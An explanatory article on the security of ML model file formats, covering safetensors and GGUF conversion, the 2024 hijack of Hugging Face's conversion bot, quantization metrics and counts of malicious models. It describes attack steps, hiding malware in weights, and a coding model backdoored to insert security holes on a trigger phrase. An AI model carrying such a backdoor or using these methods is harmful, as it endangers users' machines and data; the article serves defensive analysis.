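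Another approach is to read the pickle without executing it. *pt-loader*, a small Rust tool, parses PyTorch files under strict limits and writes safetensors. Its documentation uses a YOLO model as the example, and the restricted loader rejected every YOLO model that Kellas and colleagues tested. The tool is at version 0.1, and its developers warn that its behavior may change.

Converting a model can require rearranging its tensors. According to Hugging Face's *Torch API*, tensors must be dense and contiguous, meaning that memory holds all their numbers in order, without gaps. PyTorch can transpose a table by reading the same memory in a different order, so the converter has to copy the numbers of such a table into that order.

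The new file may also be much smaller than the old one without having lost anything. PyTorch saves all the memory behind a tensor, even if the tensor uses only part of it. In an example from its documentation, saving a tensor of five numbers taken from a tensor of 999 writes all 999 to the file.

Deleting the pickle file is the last step because that file is the only reference for the comparisons. The hub keeps earlier versions of a repository, so anyone who loads an old revision can still get the deleted file.

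### One table with two names

A language model's input embedding is a table that turns each token of the vocabulary into a list of numbers. The output layer uses a table of the same size to score every token as a possible next one. Many models use a single table for both. With 50,000 tokens and 4,000 16-bit numbers for each, it takes:

50,000 × 4,000 × 2 bytes = 400 million bytes, or 400 MB

PyTorch's own format saves this table once and points both names to it. Safetensors can't do this because it doesn't allow tensors to overlap. A converter could write the table twice, which is valid but takes 800 MB. Hugging Face's tools instead keep one name and drop the other.

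Hugging Face's *Torch shared tensors* gives several reasons for leaving tensor sharing out of the format, including that TensorFlow doesn't support it. Sharing would also make lazy loading harder, because a program that has already returned the memory for one of a tensor's names can't always return the same memory for another. Hugging Face writes that sharing creates no risk of denial of service, so it could reconsider this decision. But sharing avoids that risk only if the loader preserves it, because a loader that copied every entry separately could run out of memory on a small file.

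When a Llama-style model uses one table for two layers, the table has two names, "lm_head.weight" for the output layer and "model.embed_tokens.weight" for the embedding. Hugging Face's conversion code keeps "lm_head.weight", which comes first alphabetically, unless the model's class in Transformers marks that name as the copy. The code records the dropped name in `__metadata__`, but this entry is only informative, so the loading software needs its own logic to link both layers to the shared table.

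If the file contains only the embedding but the loader builds separate tables for the embedding and the output layer, the output layer keeps its random initial values. The model then produces nonsense, even though every tensor in the file is correct. Hugging Face's `load_model` function restores the link between the two tables and by default stops with an error if any other tensor is missing, though a programmer can turn that error off.

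Other mistakes are harder to notice. If somebody has trained the output layer separately, the two tables differ and the file needs both. If the configuration still describes them as shared, the loader may use one for both jobs, and the model may run but answer less well. When a converter saves a shared table twice and the loader doesn't restore the link, the model works as before, but further training changes the two copies independently.

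Some developers have avoided shared-tensor errors by going back to pickle, an option that Transformers 5 no longer offers. In the forum thread *Using Trainer to save a Bartforsequenceclassification model*, a user with this error could find no other workaround.

### The 2024 attack on the conversion service

Hugging Face's conversion tool runs as a web service and opens its pull requests from an official account, SFconvertbot. In February 2024, HiddenLayer's *Hijacking Safetensors Conversion on Hugging Face* showed that the service loaded pickles without restriction, so a malicious model could take it over.

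The researchers added code to AlexNet, an image-recognition model. On their local copy of the service, the conversion failed a check that the original and converted files were about the same size. Their code ran before the check, so they used it to replace the checking function with one that just joins two file names. The live service then converted the model and opened a pull request. The researchers also made the service contact their own server, which showed that malicious code could send data out.

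An attacker could have reached three things:

- **The bot's access token.** It was in an environment variable that the malicious code could read. With it, an attacker could have opened pull requests in the bot's name on any repository.
- **Other people's conversions.** In an imitation of the service, a function that the researchers had replaced was still in place after they reloaded the page. An attacker could have used this to alter every model that came later.
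- **Private repositories.** Users who converted a private model gave the service their own token, which an attacker could have stolen.

HiddenLayer did not take the bot's token or alter anyone's model. Its evidence for running code and reaching the internet comes from the real service, but its evidence for persistence comes only from the imitation.

The bot's account was valuable because people trusted it. Nobody can check a file of weights by reading it, and a security update from Hugging Face's own bot looked routine. HiddenLayer counted 42,657 contributions from the bot and found that Microsoft and Google had accepted some of them. The owners of one Google image model, which had 3.8 million downloads in a month, had merged the bot's pull request but rejected another user's change to the README file.

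The bot's files could reach users even if a repository's owner ignored its pull request. *Make using safetensors files automated*, a change to Transformers, made the library look for an open pull request when a user asked for safetensors and the repository had none. The library then loaded the file from that request, or asked the service to create one if there was none. Casey and colleagues found that owners left most of the bot's requests unmerged, but a file from a forged request could still have reached some users.

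HiddenLayer found no sign of tampering in the Google model. It asked whether somebody had already exploited the service, but had no evidence either way.

### How the service works now

The service now loads pickles with the weights_only restriction, which blocks HiddenLayer's attack. HiddenLayer contacted Hugging Face before publishing, but Hugging Face doesn't seem to have announced when it made the change.

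The current code checks whether the repository already has a safetensors file or an open pull request from the bot. If not, it converts the model and stops if the new file is more than 1 percent larger than the old one. This size check would catch a second copy of the 400 MB table in any file smaller than about 40 GB. The code then reads the new file back and opens the pull request only if every tensor it kept exactly equals the original.

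The equality test catches damaged data, but the service never runs the model, so it doesn't check whether other software will restore a dropped name. Safetensors allows "not a number" (NaN) values, but the test rejects any tensor that contains one because NaN does not equal itself.

A more serious weakness is that Hugging Face's web code still reads the bot's token in the process that opens the pickles, so another flaw in the restricted loader could expose the token again. Hugging Face may have protections that the published code doesn't show, but it would be safer to convert each model in a fresh container without the token, then have a separate program that never opens a pickle send the request. For private models, the page asks only for a token with read access, which a thief could use to copy private models but not to change them.

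One user, milad-a, reported in *Converting LLaMa 2 bin files to safetensors changes the output* that a converted model gave completely different results. But milad-a had run the original in Transformers and the converted model in TGI, Hugging Face's server software, so the format was not the only difference. A fair comparison requires running both files in the same program with the same settings. The outputs should then agree, apart from tiny rounding differences.

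### Why GGUF needs a different test

Conversion to GGUF usually has two stages. A script first copies the tensors, settings, vocabulary and chat template into a 16-bit GGUF file, and another tool then quantizes the weights. Starting from safetensors avoids the risk of running code hidden in a pickle file. For people who had only pickle files, *use weights_only in conversion script* (deepdiffuser, 2023) added PyTorch's restriction on what a pickle can load to llama.cpp's converter in March 2023.

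The tensors can still match exactly after the copying stage if the number type stays the same, but quantization changes them. *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (Kurt, 2026) gives the range of a stored Q4_0 value as the whole numbers from −8 to 7. If the block's scale is 0.1, a weight of 0.23 becomes 2, which the program reads back as 0.2, and the file does not record the 0.03 difference. Each extra bit roughly halves the typical error, but some error remains. An equality test would therefore reject good conversions as well as bad ones.

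People compare the models' outputs instead. At every position in a text, a model gives each possible next token a probability. Suppose there are only three tokens:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| Quantized | 50% | 30% | 20% |

Several measures can describe the difference:

- **Top-1 agreement** is the share of positions where both models rank the same token highest. Here they agree on A.
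- **Total variation distance** is the share of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Here it is 10 percent.
- **KL divergence** multiplies each of the original's probabilities by the logarithm of its ratio to the quantized model's, then adds the results. Here it is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.3) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.2), or about 0.04. It is zero only if the distributions are identical.
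- **Perplexity** measures how well a model predicts a real text. For one token it is 1 divided by the probability the model gave to that token. If the next token is A, perplexity rises from 1.67 to 2, but if it is C, perplexity falls from 10 to 5.

Perplexity can therefore improve while the quantized model moves away from the original. *REAL-Q* (2026) favors KL divergence partly for this reason. Developers don't ultimately train chat models to minimize perplexity, so a small perplexity change in either direction reveals little about quantization quality.

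llama.cpp includes a tool for these comparisons. It saves the original model's outputs on a text and then measures how far the quantized model's outputs differ. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) used it on 147,900 tokens of Wikipedia text. An 8-bit version can stand in for the original, as in *Task-Phase-Conditioned Expert Routing Is Not a Reliable Proxy for Quantization Sensitivity* (2026), but the test then misses any error in the 8-bit version.

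### What the measurements show

Kurt compared 13 quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the 16-bit model. These are some of the results, with GSM8K, a set of school math problems, as the test of ability:

| Type | Reduction in size | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | – | 7.32 | 77.63 |
| Q8_0 | 46.87% | 7.33 | 77.48 |
| Q5_0 | 65.19% | 7.43 | 79.08 |
| Q4_K_M | 69.41% | 7.56 | 77.41 |
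| Q4_0 | 71.03% | 7.74 | 75.66 |
| Q3_K_S | 77.23% | 8.96 | 68.31 |

The loss at Q3_K_S is clear. The gain at Q5_0 is probably chance, and Kurt warns against reading much into it.

Quantization can also change a model's answers substantially while barely changing its test score. *Accuracy is Not Enough* (Qamar, Sparrenberg and colleagues, 2026) compared five models at six levels of precision. Quantizing one model, Teuken-7B, to Q4_0 lowered its score on a test of physical common sense only from 68.9 to 68.7 percent. But about 89 of its 1,838 answers (4.84 percent) switched between right and wrong, in nearly equal numbers each way. The total variation distance was 0.56, compared with 0.136 for the slightly larger Q4_K version.

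Much of the 0.56 shift may not matter for the test, because the distance covers the whole vocabulary, including words that are not possible answers. Qamar and colleagues present these distances as measures of similarity to the original, not of correctness or safety, and set no threshold for an acceptable model.

The best test text resembles what the model will handle, such as code for a programming model. Plain text doesn't test the chat template, so the person converting the model should also check that the original and converted versions turn the same conversation into the same tokens.

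Comparing tensors for equality is still useful for checking a GGUF file that somebody else made. A user can quantize the original weights with the same version of llama.cpp and the same settings, then compare the two quantized files. Their tensors should match each other, though not the original weights. Some quantization methods use sample text to decide which weights need the most precision, so the user needs the same text for those methods.

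## How much risk non-executable formats remove

A non-executable format blocks only some of the ways a downloaded model can harm its user. The table lists seven, assuming the loader accepts only safetensors or GGUF files as weights.

| Route | Effect of the format | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Code in the weight file | Closes it | The format has no instructions to run |
| Bugs in the parser | Narrows it | A simple format leaves less room for mistakes, but a malformed file can still exploit one |
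| Chat template | Leaves it open | The template comes in the GGUF metadata or in a file beside the weights |
| Configuration and custom code | Leaves it open | The library reads these separately from the weights |
| Data hidden in the weights | Narrows it | The file can hold malware but cannot extract or start it |
| Weights trained to misbehave | Leaves it open | Conversion keeps the behavior |
| Fake or replaced repository | Narrows it | The attacker loses the weight file as a way to run code but controls everything else |

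Someone who switches from pickle to GGUF takes on the risk of memory errors, which hardly mattered before because an attacker with a malicious pickle does not need them. The switch is still a large improvement, because memory errors are much harder to exploit than pickles and a software update can fix them.

Attackers can hide data in weights because small changes to the numbers barely affect a model. Digregorio and colleagues cite two studies, EvilModel (2021) and its successor, that hid entire malware programs in a model's parameters without making it perform worse. In a 32-bit weight, replacing the lowest byte changes the value by at most about 0.003 percent. At one byte per weight, the 11.47-megabyte trojan from November 2026 would fit in about 11.5 million weights, roughly 1 percent of a model with a billion. The 16-bit type BF16 has less room, but at one bit per weight the trojan would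 still fit in 92 million weights. A pickle can also contain the code that extracts and starts the malware. With safetensors, the attacker has to get that code onto the computer in another way, such as a script or a command that the user runs.

A non-executable format gives no protection against weights trained to misbehave. For example, somebody could train a coding model to add a security hole whenever a request contains a certain phrase. If the model controls an agent that can run commands, its output can damage the computer even though every file in the download is plain data. Kellas and colleagues exclude altered weights from their threat model, and so does *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, so their counts of malicious models are no evidence of how common such training is. An attacker may not need to train the model, since a few extra lines in a chat template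 can have a similar effect.

The weight format matters least when a repository is fake. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) describes mass impersonation of the Qwen2 model on Hugging Face, which left people mining cryptocurrency for an attacker. One of the most popular fakes contained no neural network, so a rule about weight formats would not have applied to it.

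### Malicious models by format

Kellas and colleagues wrote in 2025 that almost all malicious models on Hugging Face used pickle. *Some Models Pose Security Risk*, a DeepLearning.AI news article, reports that a 2024 JFrog scan flagged around 100 models on the hub, about 95 percent of them PyTorch models and the rest Keras models. JFrog said that other security researchers might have uploaded some of the flagged models.

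Several other counts exist. *Models Are Codes* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for finding malicious models and dataset scripts. The Next Web (2026) reports results from Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, and JFrog (2026) published a new total in May.

| Source | What the search covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Models Are Codes* | Hugging Face, over three months | 91 malicious models |
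| The Next Web, on Protect AI | More than 4 million models | 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models |
| *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* | 77,974 PyTorch and Keras files | 23 malicious files |
| JFrog | Hugging Face | 495 malicious models |
| Düzgün | 226,310 repositories with GGUF files | 5 malicious repositories |

These counts can't be combined into a reliable breakdown by format, because a scanner finds only the kinds of attack it looks for. JFrog's 2024 scan searched for known exploits, and most known exploits at the time used pickle. The study of 77,974 files covered only five file extensions, all for PyTorch or Keras, so it could not have found a malicious GGUF file. It also tested only loading, skipped files larger than 16 GiB, and left out 10,815 files that needed additional software.

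They found about one malicious file in 3,400, while Düzgün found about one malicious GGUF repository in 45,000. PyTorch and Keras files are probably malicious more often, but the two rates don't show by how much, because one counts files and the other counts repositories, and Hugging Face may already have removed malicious models that earlier scans found.

Protect AI's figure of 51,700 models, which Digregorio and colleagues date to April 2025, is much larger because it includes anything suspicious. The same researchers uploaded Keras models with a harmless Lambda layer, and Protect AI's scanner marked them as suspicious, so the figure is not a count of malicious models.

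Researchers also disagree about what counts as malicious. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis* reexamined the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall. It set aside three that targeted Windows and judged 22 of the other 81 harmless to the computer. Eighteen of those 22 did little more than print a message, which proves that a pickle can run code but does not harm the user who loads it.

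Pickle's lead is too large for these biases to explain, but the 95 percent figure reflects only what JFrog looked for in 2024. No published scan seems to have searched for every route in the table equally carefully.

### An illustrative estimate

Suppose that a share *p* of attacks needs code in the weight file, and that in a share *q* of loads the software refuses files with such code. If the two are independent, refusal prevents at most *p* × *q* of all attacks before attackers change their method. With *p* = 0.95 and *q* = 0.5:

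0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475, or 47.5 percent

Out of 1,000 attempts to load a malicious model, 950 would rely on code in the weight file. The software would block 475 of those 950, and the remaining 525 of the 1,000 attempts would go ahead.

The inputs are only for illustration. The 0.95 comes from JFrog's 2024 scan, which counted models, not how often people loaded them. If *p* were 0.7, the result would be 35 percent. Nobody has measured *q*, and it can't be derived from the adoption studies because they count repositories and downloads. The people most likely to load a malicious model may also have older software than average, which would lower *q* for them. PyTorch's restricted loader also blocks malicious pickles, so only part of the total is due to non-executable formats.

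Attackers can also switch to another route. If a share *s* of the blocked attempts succeeds that way, the share prevented falls to *p* × *q* × (1 − *s*). With *s* = 0.4, it falls from 47.5 to 28.5 percent.

An attacker can even use several routes at once. In the attack that JFrog found on November 24, 2026, according to ThreatRoundup, a fake Llama model carried the same password-stealing code in two pickle files and in custom Python modules. Its chat template also tried to escape Jinja's sandbox. The attacker needed only one of these to work. Suppose the pickles would run in 50 percent of loads and the custom code in 20 percent, independently of each other. Together they would succeed in 60 percent:

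1 − (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.6

If every loader then refused pickle, the attack would still succeed in 20 percent of loads.

Five hours later, the same account published a second model with no weights, only custom code. Hugging Face's scanners raised no warning. JFrog concluded that an AI agent had built and uploaded the models, so the person directing it probably had to do very little work to change the method.

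However, *s* is unlikely to be close to 1, because the other routes usually reach fewer people. PyTorch's default settings since version 2.6 would have blocked the pickles in the fake Llama model, and the sandbox in Transformers would have blocked its template. The custom code would run only for users who had turned on trust_remote_code or whose software had a flaw that bypassed the setting. That November's malware in GGUF files needed a person or an agent to run a command.

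### When a repository offers only pickle

Transformers prefers safetensors, but if a repository offers only a pickle, it loads that, and the user's safety then depends on PyTorch's restricted loader.

This preference helps when an honest developer has left an old pickle beside a safetensors copy and somebody tampers with the pickle. It does nothing when the attacker can choose which format the victim's software will load. A malicious author can leave out the safetensors file, and someone who takes over a developer's account can delete it and upload a malicious pickle.

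In Transformers, a user can refuse pickle outright by setting `use_safetensors` to true, which makes loading fail if the library can't find a safetensors file. As of March 2025, this made models in at least a fifth of popular repositories unavailable. The restricted loader is less disruptive, since it would have rejected a model in only about 15 percent of the pickle-only repositories that Kellas and colleagues examined. Even so, those repositories together had 79.6 million downloads a month.

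Users who need a blocked model may turn the ban off or download a converted copy from a stranger, and both weaken the protection. An organization can avoid this by converting each required model once, on an isolated machine, and giving its staff the safetensors copy. This gets easier over time because few popular new models contain pickle.

A loader can also fall back to pickle without warning the user. Digregorio and colleagues found this in skops, the format for scikit-learn models. Skops includes a function that loads a model to write its documentation page. If the model file was not a valid ZIP archive, the function opened it with joblib, which can run any code in the file. An attacker could therefore give a pickle the extension ".skops", and its code would run when somebody used the function on it. One of Hugging Face's scanners labeled the researchers' test file "not a pickle" because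 of that extension, although two others flagged it as unsafe. Since version 0.13.0, skops has required the user's permission before using joblib.

A loader is safer if it stops when a file fails to parse. A ban on pickle also has to cover every part of a model, not just the main weights.

### Higher costs and misplaced trust

Non-executable formats remove the easiest attack, which is hiding code in a pickle file. Without pickle, an attacker usually has to find a bug, get permission to run custom code, or persuade somebody to run a command. AI agents can now produce new attacks in hours, so the formats may do more to reduce the number of victims a malicious model reaches than to make one harder to create.

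Digregorio and colleagues write that formats containing only weights "merely shift the trust problem", because the user still has to get the model's code from somewhere. That is true of models with custom code, but Siddiq and colleagues found such code in fewer than 2 percent of Hugging Face repositories.

Digregorio and colleagues have better support for their concern about the word "safe". In the survey that asked about Keras's safe_mode, 28 of 53 respondents worried about arbitrary code execution when PyTorch's weights_only option was off, and only 13 when it was on. The researchers had told them that turning it on meant getting the model's definition separately, possibly from shared code. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub with security scanners, such as Hugging Face.

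Digregorio and colleagues uploaded two skops files that exploited flaws they had found, and Hugging Face labeled both "Safe". None of its scanners supported the format, but one reported "No issue" and another "not a model", and Hugging Face based the label on these results. The researchers recommend more transparent labels. For a safetensors model, a hub could state that the weight file contains no code and list any custom code or chat template separately.

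Misplaced trust would have to change people's behavior a great deal to cancel the benefit. If refusing code in weight files prevents 47.5 percent of attacks, people would have to load about 1.9 times as many malicious models to suffer as many attacks as before, or 1.4 times as many with the substitution assumed above. The survey measured how comfortable people felt, not how many more models they would load, and none of its questions were about safetensors.
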